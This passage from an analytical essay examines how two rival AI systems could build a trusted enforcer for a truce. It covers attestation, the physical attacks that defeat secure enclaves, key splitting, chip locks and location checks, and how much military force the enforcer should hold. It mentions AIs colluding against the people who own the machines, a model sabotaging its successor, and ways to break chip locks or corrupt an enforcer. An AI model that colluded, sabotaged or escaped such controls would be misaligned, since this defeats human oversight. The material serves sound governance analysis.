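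The calculation assumes that each test is an independent chance to find the flaw. If B can't recognise that kind of flaw, examining nine candidates is no better than examining one. The method also takes ten times the resources to build, which is manageable for a small program but may be prohibitive for a large network. And the draw doesn't protect against a mistake in the specification or a training method that goes wrong every time.

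### A neutral inspector

The weaker party, B, could ask for help from an outsider, C, that is as capable as A and has no stake in the deal. C could also inspect A's secrets without showing them to B. But A could bribe C, just as it could bribe an escrow holder, and C may have plans of its own for an enforcer that controls so many machines.

C is easiest to trust when others can repeat its work. Hatta suggests that independent organisations rebuild AI models, at least in part, and publish the hashes. If C published a false hash, anyone who repeated the build could expose it. An inspector's opinion that a network has no hidden preferences is much harder to check, so B should give it less weight.

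### Who checks the checkers?

Each safeguard relies on something that could be corrupt, such as B's second compiler, the inspector C, or the AI models that A and B use as auditors. Treutlein and colleagues point out that Anthropic already has this problem. It uses Claude models to write research code, generate training data and assess newer Claude models, so in the worst case a model could sabotage its successor.

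The economist Leonid Hurwicz shared the 2007 Nobel prize for work on designing the rules of economic institutions. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007) discusses the Roman poet Juvenal's complaint that guards need guarding too, which leads to an endless chain of guards if every guard needs another.

Hurwicz answered that the chain of guards can form a circle. One guard watches the treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. Voters can play a similar part in a democracy, because the officials who supervise the police answer to the people the police protect. Hurwicz also believed that some people won't take bribes, and noted that some devices need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. A small program with a proof is perhaps the closest A and B can get to a device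 that needs no guard.

The two AIs can check each other's contributions to the enforcer, and both can check the enforcer itself, which later monitors them both. Their rivalry helps because each would have reason to expose a trick by the other.

Hurwicz's circle works only if being watched keeps the guards honest, and it may not if they can collude. Suppose three guards could steal a treasure worth 90 and split it equally, but each would lose a job worth 20. Each would gain 10. A reward of 40 for reporting the plot would tempt any of them to betray the others, but someone has to fund the reward and make sure it gets paid. For A and B, the more likely danger is that they collude with each other. An enforcer they both approve may still be dangerous to everyone else, including the people who own the machines.

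The circle also fails when a guard can no longer understand or control what it watches. If B can't understand A's work, B's approval means little. If the enforcer has grown stronger than A and B together, they may be unable to stop it even if they notice that it has gone wrong. If neither party can recognise a badly trained network, they may approve one even after honestly watching every step.

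## Checking that the agreed enforcer is what is running

Once A and B have approved a program, each still needs to know that the machine holding their stakes runs that program. A technician working for A could load a copy with one extra line that returns A's deposit whatever the verdict. B can't catch this by requesting the program's hash from the machine, because the altered copy can send the hash of the approved one. Watching the launch isn't enough either if A can swap the program later.

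### How attestation works

Chipmakers aim to solve this problem with secure enclaves, parts of a chip that should keep a program and its data safe even from the machine's owner. The chip encrypts whatever the program stores in memory and can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, people already use enclaves to train private AI models and protect encrypted chats.

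B could check the enforcer like this:

1. At the factory, the maker stores a secret key in the chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the enforcer starts, the chip computes the program's hash. Engineers call this the launch measurement.
3. B sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the hash and B's number.
5. B checks that the maker vouches for the key, that the signature is valid, that the report contains the right number, and that the hash is the approved program's.

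The random number prevents A from reusing a report that the chip signed before A swapped the program. But the procedure works only if the secret key stays in the chip. If A gets a copy of the key, it can sign a report about the approved program on any computer while running something else.

A valid report shows that the approved program started, but not whether that program has hidden preferences or whether the chip is still unchanged a month later. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's compliance with AI treaties. One tool it describes is a regular ping, in which B sends a new random number every few seconds and expects a signed reply. If A switched the machine off to tamper with it, the replies would stop. But if A had a copy of the signing key, it could have another computer reply.

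B also has to know which machine it is checking. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which showed that a user can verify an honest server and then send its data to a malicious one. Sardar's team tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. A could do the same to B by running the approved enforcer on one machine for B to check and giving the stakes to another. If B's inspector recorded the public key of the chip at the site, B could at least tell that chip's reports from any other's.

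### Who B has to trust

Attestation saves B from having to trust A's word, but B then has to trust several others:

- The chip's designer could include a backdoor.
- The factory could alter the design or keep copies of the keys.
- The company that vouches for the keys could vouch for one that isn't in any chip.
- The programmers who write the chip's built-in software could make a mistake that exposes the key.
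- The people who ship, install and repair the machine could tamper with it.
- The owner of the building could let someone in, or a government could order it to.

If each of these six has an independent 2% chance of failing B, the chance that none does is about 89%. The deal needs at least 86% reliability when each party loses 5 points from a faulty enforcer, so this leaves little room for flaws in the enforcer itself.

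The built-in software sometimes has flaws. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which an AMD server chip derives its attestation key. Tom's Hardware reported another flaw, Fabricked, that let a malicious operator read an enclave's memory and forge reports. AMD responded to Fabricked with software updates.

### What physical access can do

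In October 2025, researchers from Purdue and Georgia Tech disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. They put a device costing under $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory to obtain attestation keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that this also broke the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, because it relies on those processors. An attacker could run AI programs without protection and still pass attestation.

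*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces such attacks to how the chips encrypt memory. The same data in the same place always encrypts to the same result, so someone who watches for long enough can learn from the repeats. Changing the encryption requires new hardware.

Later attacks were cheaper and did more. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues published *DDRop*, an attack that uses $159 worth of parts and needs only one brief visit to the machine, if the attacker already controls its other software. On Intel's system, they got their own program to pass attestation as a trusted one, which is what B has to worry about. The researchers say nobody had previously changed protected data, rather than just reading it, on an up-to-date Intel system of this type (The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026)). Two attacks on AMD's enclaves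 followed in November, one of which also allows forged reports (The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026)).

Intel and AMD say physical attacks of this type were always out of scope for their enclaves. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically after an earlier attack.

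In December 2025, AMD did release extra protection against a different physical attack, even though it also considered that attack out of scope (AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). It is also adding tamper-resistant hardware to some chips, according to Amir's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (2026), though apparently not to the server processors that these attacks target.

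The makers' position is reasonable for an ordinary customer of a large cloud company, because the company guards its buildings and would lose business if it stole from its customers. But if the enforcer runs in A's own data centre, the guards work for A, and $159 is small compared with the stakes. B should treat an attestation from a machine that A can reach as weak evidence. An attestation is much stronger evidence if neither party can reach the machine alone.

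### Making a chip that both sides trust

The United States and Russia faced this problem in nuclear arms control. Each was willing to trust chips made in its own country, but in decades of talks they never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, because each feared that the other's spies would secretly add something to it.

A and B could try to do better by watching a chip's manufacture from design to packaging, as they do with the enforcer itself. Harack and colleagues expect strong resistance to this for the most advanced chips. Companies such as TSMC, which makes them, and Nvidia, which designs them, owe their lead partly to trade secrets that observers might learn, though there are fewer secrets to protect at an older factory.

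The Glass Perimeter design avoids the problem by letting each side use its own chips. Its optical splitter contains no electronics, so nobody can hide a program in it. The design is a good way to check what goes in and out, but A and B still need a machine to hold the enforcer's keys.

### Opening a sample

If A and B can't watch the chips being made, they can buy a batch, pick some at random and take those apart. They have to pick the chips together, after delivery, or A could keep any chips it had altered out of the sample.

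Suppose 1% of the chips in a large batch are bad and they open 300 of them. Each has a 99% chance of being good, so the chance that all 300 are good is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. They therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad chip, and the size of the batch hardly matters.

But if A altered only one chip in a batch of 10,000, opening 300 would find it just 3% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, they would have to open, and so destroy, 9,500 chips. Harack and colleagues likewise say that random inspection can work when a cheat has to alter many chips, but not when a single bad chip would let an attacker into the whole system.

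An enforcer that needs only one chip is easier to protect. A and B could buy 301 chips, inspect 300 by opening them, which destroys them, and use the one that is left. If one chip in the batch is bad, the chance that they end up using it is 1 in 301. At $30,000 a chip, the destroyed chips would cost $9 million, which is a small price if the deal covers much of the world's computing power.

This assumes that opening a bad chip reveals the flaw. If it reveals the flaw only half the time, the 95% in the first example falls to 78%. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and inspectors would have to photograph each layer, then strip it off to reach the next. Harack and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is feasible. They also know of no way to prove that two chips are identical, so finding no flaws in a sample doesn't show that the chips A and B want to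 use are free of them.

Some flaws may not show up in ordinary photographs of a chip. In 2013, a team led by Georg Becker showed how to sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of parts of its silicon, without altering its layout. Another team later found that an electron microscope can reveal such changes, but inspectors have to know to look for them.

### Old and simple chips

Inspectors can reliably photograph a chip with one layer and much larger features. Using an old chip also helps, because if it left the factory before A and B existed, neither can have planted a flaw in its design. Its maker might have, though, and someone could have replaced the chip since.

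The drawback is slower computation, and how much that matters depends on the enforcer's job. A processor from the 1990s would be fast enough for a program that counts transfers, checks signatures and releases stakes, but too slow for a neural network that has to decide whether selling attack software to C breaks the truce.

A and B could run the network on fast chips that nobody has verified, and use a simple chip to hold the keys and record hashes of all the network's inputs and outputs. A and B each rerun the ruling on their own machines, and if both get the recorded result, the simple chip carries it out. This requires a network that always gives exactly the same output for the same input, and it requires A and B to show each other all the evidence. A losing party could also lie about its result, so they need a rule for disagreements.

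### Sealed sites with inspectors from both sides

Whatever chip they choose, A and B have to keep each other from tampering with it. For about two decades, American inspectors stood outside a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory and X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile. Inspectors from the other side did the same in Utah.

Harack and colleagues propose something similar for data centres. Inspectors would work intensively while the site is being set up, then return for repairs, for random checks, and whenever one side demands it. Between visits, cameras, microphones, radar and motion sensors would watch the hardware, and seals would show if anyone had opened it. For the most sensitive checks, they suggest using a data centre that both sides have inspected, on neutral territory.

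Sensors that record a chip's power use in detail can leak the data it is processing, so A and B would have to agree on coarser readings. The chip could also erase its keys as soon as a sensor detected tampering, but then either party could shut down the enforcer by setting off a sensor, for example by kicking the case.

Finding every hidden device gets harder as devices shrink. Harack and colleagues cite a finding that few institutions, if any, could withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states, and A and B may be more capable than those states. A sealed site probably gives them time to notice an attack and fall back on other defences, but not permanent safety.

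Checking is harder for parties that join later, because they didn't see the launch. A and B could film the launch at several sites and publish hashes of the code and the films so widely that nobody could later alter every copy.

### Splitting the keys

A and B can also split power among several machines so that no single one is worth corrupting. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret among three holders so that any two can recover it but one alone learns nothing about it.

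Suppose the secret is 7. Someone picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 5, and computes 7 + 5, 7 + 2 × 5 and 7 + 3 × 5. Each holder gets the remainder after dividing one of these by 11, so the shares are 1, 6 and 0. The first two holders can subtract 1 from 6 to find the random number, 5. They then subtract 5 from 1, which gives −4, and add 11 to get 7. The first holder alone knows only that the secret plus some random number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, and every secret from 0 to 10 fits that equally well. Real keys are split the same way, with far larger numbers.

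Whoever splits the secret or puts it back together briefly has all of it. To avoid this, cryptographers have designed signature schemes in which the holders create the key in shares from the start. Each holder then contributes part of a signature, and the whole key never exists on any machine.

With such a scheme, A, B and an outsider, C, could each run a copy of the enforcer and hold one share of the key that controls the stakes. Any two shares are enough to sign a payment, and each party uses its share only if its own copy orders that payment. If A alters its copy, B and C can still carry out the agreed enforcer's verdict, so B doesn't need A to attest to what its machine is running. B does need C to be honest, because A and C together could sign any payment. Running each copy on a different type of chip would also help, since otherwise one flaw might expose all three shares.

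### Sharing the computation

With three copies, all three machines see the evidence. If A and B want to keep their evidence secret, they can use secure multiparty computation, in which several computers work out a result together without any of them seeing the inputs.

Addition is the simplest case. Suppose A has 40 hidden machines, B has 25, and they want to reveal only the total. A splits 40 into three numbers that look random, 12, 95 and 33. They add up to 140, which counts as 40 because everyone ignores the hundreds. B splits 25 into 71, 8 and 46 in the same way. The first computer receives 12 and 71 and reports 83. The second receives 95 and 8 and reports 3, and the third receives 33 and 46 and reports 79. The three reports add up to 165, so the total is 65. Even two computers that pooled the numbers they received would learn nothing beyond the total, so all three would have to collude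 to uncover either party's number. B can still subtract its own 25 from the total to get A's 40, so splitting the computation hides only what the result doesn't reveal.

Multiplication takes extra messages between the computers, and a neural network needs billions of multiplications. In 2023, a system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token, roughly a word or part of one, from LLaMA-7B, a fairly small model. Faster methods have appeared since, but running a large network this way is still slow. The approach is better suited to small, sensitive steps, such as comparing two secret bids or signing a payment.

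### Why two holders aren't enough

If any k of the n holders can use the key together, k dishonest holders can misuse it, and n − k + 1 can block its use.

| Holders | Needed to act | Can misuse the key | Can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | any 1 | both |
| 2 | 2 | both | any 1 |
| 3 | 2 | any 2 | any 2 |
| 5 | 3 | any 3 | any 3 |
| 5 | 4 | any 4 | any 2 |

The two thresholds always add up to n + 1. With two holders the sum is 3, so one threshold must be 1. This means A and B can each take everything alone, or they can each block everything alone.

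Blocking does less harm, but a cheat can still profit from it. If A breaks the truce and then refuses to sign, nobody can pay out either deposit, and A can offer to release B's in return for its own. Adding a deadline creates the same dilemma that the truce contract faces when its reporters disagree. Returning both deposits leaves A unpunished, while destroying both lets A threaten B. Shared computation between two parties has a similar weakness, since one may see the result first and stop before the other sees it.

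Adding a third holder removes the deadlock, but A could bribe that holder. If there are five holders (A, B and three outsiders) and any three can act, A would have to corrupt two outsiders to steal the stakes. The remaining holders could still act with two outsiders missing if both A and B were willing to sign, but with only one missing if A refused.

Split keys work best for assets that move only with a valid signature, such as coins on a ledger. The key holders can control a machine in A's building only if it has a lock that checks for their signature and that A can't remove.

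## Locks on chips, vehicles and other machines

Lenders already put locks like this on cars. In *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks* (1997), the computer scientist Nick Szabo described an ideal version, in which a car bought on credit starts only with the right digital key. If the buyer stops paying, a smart contract gives the lender control of the key. The final payment permanently switches off the lender's access. *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* adds that for a lease, the final payment would switch off the driver's access instead.

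Cruder versions were becoming common by 2006, though Szabo wrote in *smart contracts expand credit* (2006) that they involved far more manual work than he had imagined. A starter-interrupt device is a small box on the wire that carries the start signal to a car's starter motor. If the driver falls behind on payments, it breaks the circuit and the engine won't start. It doesn't shut off a running engine, so it can't stop a car on a motorway. With simple models, the driver types in a new code after each payment. Others have a mobile-phone connection, so the lender can send a signal and often track the car too. American lenders use these devices mainly for borrowers with poor credit, and the New York Times reported in 2014 that lenders had fitted them to about two million vehicles.

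A mechanic who finds the box can reconnect the wire. The box is still useful to lenders because they have a legal claim on the car. In most US states, a lender can tow the car away after a default without going to court first, as long as it doesn't breach the peace. If the borrower resists, a court can order the car's return and send an officer to collect it. The box mostly saves the lender the cost of towing. If A removed a lock from its machines, B would have no such legal remedy to fall back on.

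The lender's access is also a weakness, because someone else could use it. The Nakamoto Institute's *Credit with Privity* explains that the challenge is to make repossession easy for the creditor but theft difficult for everyone else. In 2010, a man laid off by a car dealer in Austin, Texas, used a former colleague's password to disable more than 100 customers' cars.

### Chips that need a licence

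A lock on computing power would give A and B more leverage than a lock on a car, because almost any AI needs computing power and can't quickly make more chips. The simplest version is a renewable licence: the chip works only while it holds a valid signed licence, which covers a fixed time or amount of computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a regulator that renews a chip's licence only if its owner has met agreed conditions. A and B could give this job to their enforcer, which would stop renewing A's licences if A broke the truce.

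Licensed chips work like a deposit that A can keep using, so A doesn't have to lock up computing power it needs. But the penalty arrives late. Suppose licences last 30 days and the enforcer renews them all on the first of the month. If A attacks on the second, its chips keep working for almost the whole month, and by then it may have won. One-day licences would shorten the delay to a day at most, but any fault that kept the enforcer offline for a day would stop both parties' chips.

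### A supervisor in every box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious lock, called a FlexHEG. Each AI chip and its memory would be sealed in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can report on the chip's work, encrypt its output or stop it. Tampering with the case would wipe the secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses, permanently disabling the chip. The design would be public, so that A and B could both examine it.

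*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a way to require joint consent for any change to the rules on these processors. Each processor stores the public keys of a few approvers, such as major states, and new rules take effect only if every approver signs them. The rules also expire, perhaps after three months, and a processor without valid rules can block its chip. A majority can extend the existing rules, so that one approver can't get everyone's chips blocked by refusing to sign new ones.

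With five approvers, the chips stop only if at least three refuse to sign. But if A and B are the only approvers, a majority means both of them, so either can shut down all the chips by refusing. They need at least one outside approver, just as they need a third holder for a split key.

The second processor can inspect a computation but not its purpose. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a chip searching software for weaknesses, where the processor can't determine whether the chip's owner wants to repair them or exploit them. A FlexHEG could therefore limit the size of the models A trains, or carry out a penalty a judge had chosen, but it couldn't determine by itself whether A had broken the truce.

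Petrie and colleagues were confident in 2025 that some version was feasible, though they expected early versions to compromise on security. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimated that building the second processor into all leading chip designs might take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for training the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If chipmakers started in December 2026, the transition would end between mid-2030 and late 2034.

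Adding a case and processor to existing chips would be quicker. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to two years for development and another year to produce and fit the parts. However, an owner may find it easier to separate an added part from the chip. Changing the chips' built-in software is faster still, and might be enough to make existing chips require a licence. But an attacker with physical access to the chip can sometimes load unapproved software by disturbing the voltage just as the chip checks the software's signature.

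Petrie and Aarne also guess that AI developers would put up with extra costs of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level backing.

### Limits on the links between chips

A and B could instead limit how many chips can work together. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, but a finished model can run on far fewer and sends out only its answers. Scher and Thiergart therefore like the idea of dividing chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and a very slow link to the outside.

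Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, and at each training step a pod has to send 2 bytes for every parameter, or 200 gigabytes. Over a link that carries 1 megabyte a second, one step takes more than two days, and 100,000 steps take over 600 years. The same link can carry about 250,000 tokens of text a second, which is plenty for answering questions.

But if A found a way to train with a thousandth of the data, those 100,000 steps would take only about 230 days. Scher and Thiergart warn that new training methods could defeat such limits, and that strict limits might rule out legitimate work with images or video. Pods are attractive mainly because A and B could set them up with existing technology and check them with cameras and inspectors, without seeing each other's code. Pods wouldn't stop A from hacking B, because hacking requires little data, but they could reassure B that A wasn't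 secretly training a much stronger successor.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing licences and fixed sets of chips alongside FlexHEGs, because these simpler measures could reduce risks sooner.

### Checking where a chip is

A could remove a lock more easily if it took the chip to a private workshop. To prevent this, B can check the chip's location by timing its signed replies to pings from a trusted server. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can't be much more than 100 kilometres from the server. A can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but to make it seem closer, A would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a computer near the server.

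Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds of location check, including satellite positioning and video inspections. They found that only timed replies and physical inspections were accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable enough. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

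Timed replies can still only locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so they can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. They also can't show who is using a chip remotely. If A rented out its chips to C, B would see them in the right place but wouldn't learn that C was using them to run an attack.

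### US law and products in late 2026

Interest in location checks has grown mainly because of smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers got more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them. A House committee passed a version in March 2026. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) says this version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose the method, such as timed replies or on-site audits. Rehman objects that the audits would only have to be periodic. A cheat that can predict when inspectors will come can move the evidence first. In mid-November, Congress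 was still negotiating the bill as part of its annual defence legislation.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include the chip designer Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

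On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the US that rent out its chips to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool is free and already covers more than 100,000 chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It relies on attestation, which only Nvidia's newer chips support. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date and didn't say what would happen to companies that refused.

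The bill and the tool are both meant for finding chips that have been diverted, which is much less than A and B need. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that chips shouldn't contain kill switches. A and B would probably have to develop a lock that they both control, or pay a chipmaker to do it.

### Checking a data centre

Until they have such chips, A and B can rely more on inspectors. Scher and Thiergart consider how states could check each other's data centres, assuming that a cheat might spend billions of dollars to avoid detection. They estimated in 2024 how long each method would take to get ready, and rated its feasibility:

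| Method | Time needed | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Register of all AI chips and their locations | under 1 year | high |
| Inspectors who count and identify chips | under 1 year | high |
| Cameras inside data centres | under 1 year | high |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves | under 2 years | high |
| Records of every transfer during chip production | 1–3 years | medium |
| Location checks by timed replies | 2–4 years | high |
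| Seals and other signs of tampering on chips | 1–5 years | high |

The quickest methods depend more on access to buildings than on new technology. Two rivals may find that access harder to grant than states would, because inspections reveal weaknesses.

Scher and Thiergart discuss accounting for the hours each chip works, because counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. With 100,000 chips, A has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If A has promised not to do any training run of 20 million chip-hours or more, it must account for more than 52 million of its 72 million chip-hours, or about 72%, so that too few remain for a secret run.

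A data centre that both parties trust can check A's records by repeating some of the work. It would need A's code and models, and would have to keep them secret from B. Scher and Thiergart think such a data centre would be hard to set up.

Measuring the chips' power use reveals less about A's work, but A could disguise training as other work, perhaps by running it 20% slower. An inspector can make this harder by reading the code once while recording the power use of approved work. After that, B watches only for changes in the power pattern.

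A could also spread one large training run over many small sites with about 5,000 chips each. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the leading chips. Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many AI agreements, even soon, if they had enough political will and access to each other's sites. But most of the methods they review still needed years of development.

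### When a lock is worth breaking

A lock protects the deal only as long as breaking it costs more than it yields. Suppose A cheats and its chips stop working. Each chip is worth $30,000 to A if A can remove the lock, and nothing otherwise. Finding a way to remove the lock costs $100 million, and using that method costs another $1,000 per chip.

With 1,000 chips, A would spend $101 million to recover $30 million, so the lock would deter it. With 100,000 chips, A would spend $200 million to recover $3 billion. The lock stops deterring A at about 3,450 chips. If half of all attempts destroyed the chip, that number would rise to about 7,100, which is still small for an AI with large data centres, though the same lock could easily deter a smuggler.

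Even a lock that A can break may give B time to prepare. If A needs six months to unlock its chips, B has those six months while the chips stand idle. But A could work out how to break the lock before it cheats.

Locks could make a deal less stable if one side can free its chips before the other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares agreements that only check what each side does with agreements that also restrict its chips. Suppose side B catches side A cheating. If the agreement only involves checks, B can respond at once with all its chips. If it also restricts chips, A has already freed its own, while B's stay restricted until B can free them too.

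Locks that slow a victim's response could make cheating more attractive. Suppose two sides, A and B, each value keeping their agreement at 1, winning a race for dominance at 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. Racing brings a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the side that cheats first wins 75% of the time when there is no catastrophe, the expected value of cheating is 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01, almost the same as keeping the agreement. If locks slow the victim's response and raise that 75% to 85%, the expected value rises to 1.15. A and B could agree to free B's chips as soon as a judge finds that A has cheated, but then B could free its own chips by corrupting the judge.

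A might also build new chips without the locks. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that any state able to make chips could gradually leave an agreement this way, so a FlexHEG can't bind such a state forever.

### Which assets can a lock hold?

A lock holds best on a machine that its owner can neither replace nor operate by hand.

| Asset | How well a lock holds | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI chips | best | the lock can be part of the chip, and few factories can make another |
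| Advanced chip factories | well | they need parts and engineers from outside |
| Robots and modern vehicles | for a while | the owner can replace the software or the controller |
| Power stations and ordinary factories | poorly | staff can run much of the equipment by hand |
| Weapons | poorly against their owner | the owner will accept almost any cost to use them in a war |
| Territory | not at all | land has nothing to switch off |

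The most advanced chip factories depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and need its parts and engineers to keep the machines running. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and its customer TSMC could disable these machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. An AI that seized such a factory would have trouble restarting it without outside help.

Robots and modern vehicles also need software, but their owners have more options when a machine is locked. In 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth almost $5 million from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine. CNN reported that the thieves found the machines had been locked remotely when they reached Chechnya. The thieves could still sell the parts or look for someone to remove the locks. By 2017, some American farmers were using pirated software from Ukraine to get around the restrictions on their John Deere tractors.

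Much of the electricity system can run without its digital controls. In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. A power station's owner could similarly bypass a lock on its controls, though modern plants would be harder to run this way than old ones. Likewise, a factory press with a motor and a switch is easier to free from a lock than a production line that depends on its maker's software.

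When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. Some analysts have estimated that Ukraine could have gained full control of the warheads in 12 to 18 months. For newer weapons such as drones, Petrie and colleagues say it would be very difficult to make sure that an owner couldn't replace the controlling chip once a conflict began. A lock on a weapon is more useful against a thief who has only a few hours than against an owner who has time to bypass or replace it.

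Land can't be locked the way a machine can. If A and B agree that a valley belongs to B, a contract can stop A's machines there only if they have locks. Machines without locks will stay until A withdraws them or someone forces them out.

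## Giving the enforcer physical force

If A's machines have no locks and stay in B's valley, the enforcer needs machines of its own to drive them out. A and B could give it drones, armed robots or the right to command part of their forces. How much force it needs depends on how much force A and B keep.

### How strong the enforcer should be

Suppose A and B start with 50 units of force each and give the enforcer 10 each, leaving them with 40 each and the enforcer with 20. Assume for simplicity that forces on the same side add up and that the larger total always wins.

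If A attacks B, the enforcer helps B, and together they have 60 against A's 40. A can foresee this, so it has no reason to attack. The same is true for B. The enforcer can't seize power either, because A and B together have 80 against its 20.

But suppose A has 60, B has 25 and the enforcer has 15. The enforcer and B together have only 40, so they can't stop A from breaking the deal. In general, the arrangement works only if each of the three has less than half of the total force.

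An enforcer that fights alongside the victim can be smaller than one that fights alone. To overpower a cheat by itself, it would need more than a third of each party's force, but with the victim's help a fifth is enough. If A and B start with 50 units each and both give one to the enforcer, B and the enforcer together have 51 units against A's 49, but A could win by secretly building three more. If both give 10, A would have to build more than 20 in secret.

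Real forces don't simply add up. If a surprise attack by A destroyed more than half of B's 40 units before the enforcer could react, A would win. To defeat A even if B lost everything at once, the enforcer would have to be stronger than A alone, for example with 34 units against 33 each for A and B.

Allies also do worse if they fight separately. In a standard model of combat by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, a side's strength is the square of its numbers. If the enforcer and B attack A together, they win with about 45 of their 60 units left. If the enforcer attacks alone and loses before B attacks, B still wins but has only 20 units left.

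### The same force can rob an honest party

The enforcer and B together can beat A whether or not A has cheated. If B corrupts the enforcer, the two can take everything A has, using the same 60 units against A's 40 that would have punished A for a breach. A weaker enforcer would protect A from robbery but would also make cheating safer for A. A therefore has to rely on auditing the enforcer before giving it any force.

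A and B could instead build two enforcers with 10 units each. If B corrupts one, B's side has 50 units, but A and the honest enforcer also have 50 together, so B can't be sure of winning. However, if A corrupts one of the enforcers and then cheats, the sides are also equal, and the punishment may fail.

A corrupt enforcer is easier to resist when there are more parties. Suppose ten parties have 9 units of force each and the enforcer has 10. A corrupt enforcer with one accomplice has 19 units, and the other nine parties have 81 if they stand together. They might not stand together, though, and five parties with the enforcer's help could rob the other five, with 55 units against 45.

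### When one party grows faster

A balance that works today may not last. If A's force grows by 10% a month from 40 while the others' forces stay constant, A passes their combined 60 after about 4.3 months. B can predict this and may decide to attack while it still has a chance.

Fearon described how this kind of shift can cause wars that both sides would rather avoid. Suppose A and B share machines that will produce goods worth 1 this year and 5 in all later years combined. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.5, and the winner takes all the machines' output from then on. Each side has a 50% chance of winning a war this year, but A's chance will rise to 90% next year.

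If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 = 2.5. If B waits, A can get 0.9 × 5 − 0.5 = 4 next year by fighting, so A won't settle for less than 4 of the remaining 5. That leaves B at most 1 next year. Even if A gives B everything the machines produce this year, B gets no more than 2 in total. B therefore attacks now, although an equal split would have given both sides 3.

A would gladly promise B an equal split to avoid the war, but would have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger. Powell argued that large, rapid shifts in power cause the various commitment problems Fearon described. Bargaining fails when the amount one side can get by fighting rises by more than a war would waste. In the example, A's amount rises by 1.5, from 2.5 to 4, while a war wastes only 1. If A's chance of winning rose only to 60%, A could still get just 2.5 by fighting next year, and B could safely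 wait.

An enforcer that can hold A to an equal split next year removes B's reason to attack this year, but the enforcer's force has to grow as A's does. One way to do this is for each party to give the enforcer half of any new force it builds. If A and B start with 40 units each and the enforcer with 20, and A then builds 100, A keeps 50 of them and has 90, while the enforcer has 70. However much A builds, the enforcer and B together have 20 units more than A, and A and B together have 60 more than the enforcer.

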